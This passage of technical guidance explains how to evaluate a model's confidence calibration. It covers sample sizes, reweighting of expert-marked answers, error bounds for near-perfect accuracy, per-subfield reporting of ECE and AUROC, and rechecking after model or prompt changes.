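These numbers are for one confidence bin. If a fifth of the model's answers have a confidence near 0.9, a random sample needs about 690 questions to include 138 such answers. It is cheaper to run the model on many questions first and have experts mark a larger share of the high-confidence answers, which people are most likely to act on. The analyst must then weight the answers to restore their original proportions before computing overall accuracy, ECE or AUROC. Several questions about the same patient or machine provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

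The formula doesn't work well when accuracy is close to 100%. If a model is right on all $n$ answers, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. Sixty correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of 5%, and testing a stated confidence of 99% takes about 300 answers without a mistake.

Evaluations should report the signed overconfidence gap, ECE and AUROC separately for each subfield. A subfield with too few answers for a useful estimate should be reported as untested, not merged into a reassuring average. AUROC often needs a larger sample than the other two measures. With 138 answers and 90% accuracy, there are only about 14 errors, and the standard error of AUROC is around 0.08 if confidence is unrelated to correctness.

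If the gap is large but the AUROC is good, it may be enough to fit a temperature and an offset on half of the marked questions, then test them on the other half. If the AUROC is near 0.5, the department needs a different confidence signal, such as sampling agreement, or enough marked answers to train one. Kapoor and colleagues' figure of 1,000 answers is a reasonable first target for training. Until the department has a signal that works, people have to check every answer that matters. A new model version, a changed prompt or a new kind of question can undo the correction, so the department should repeat the check on a fresh sample after any of these changes.
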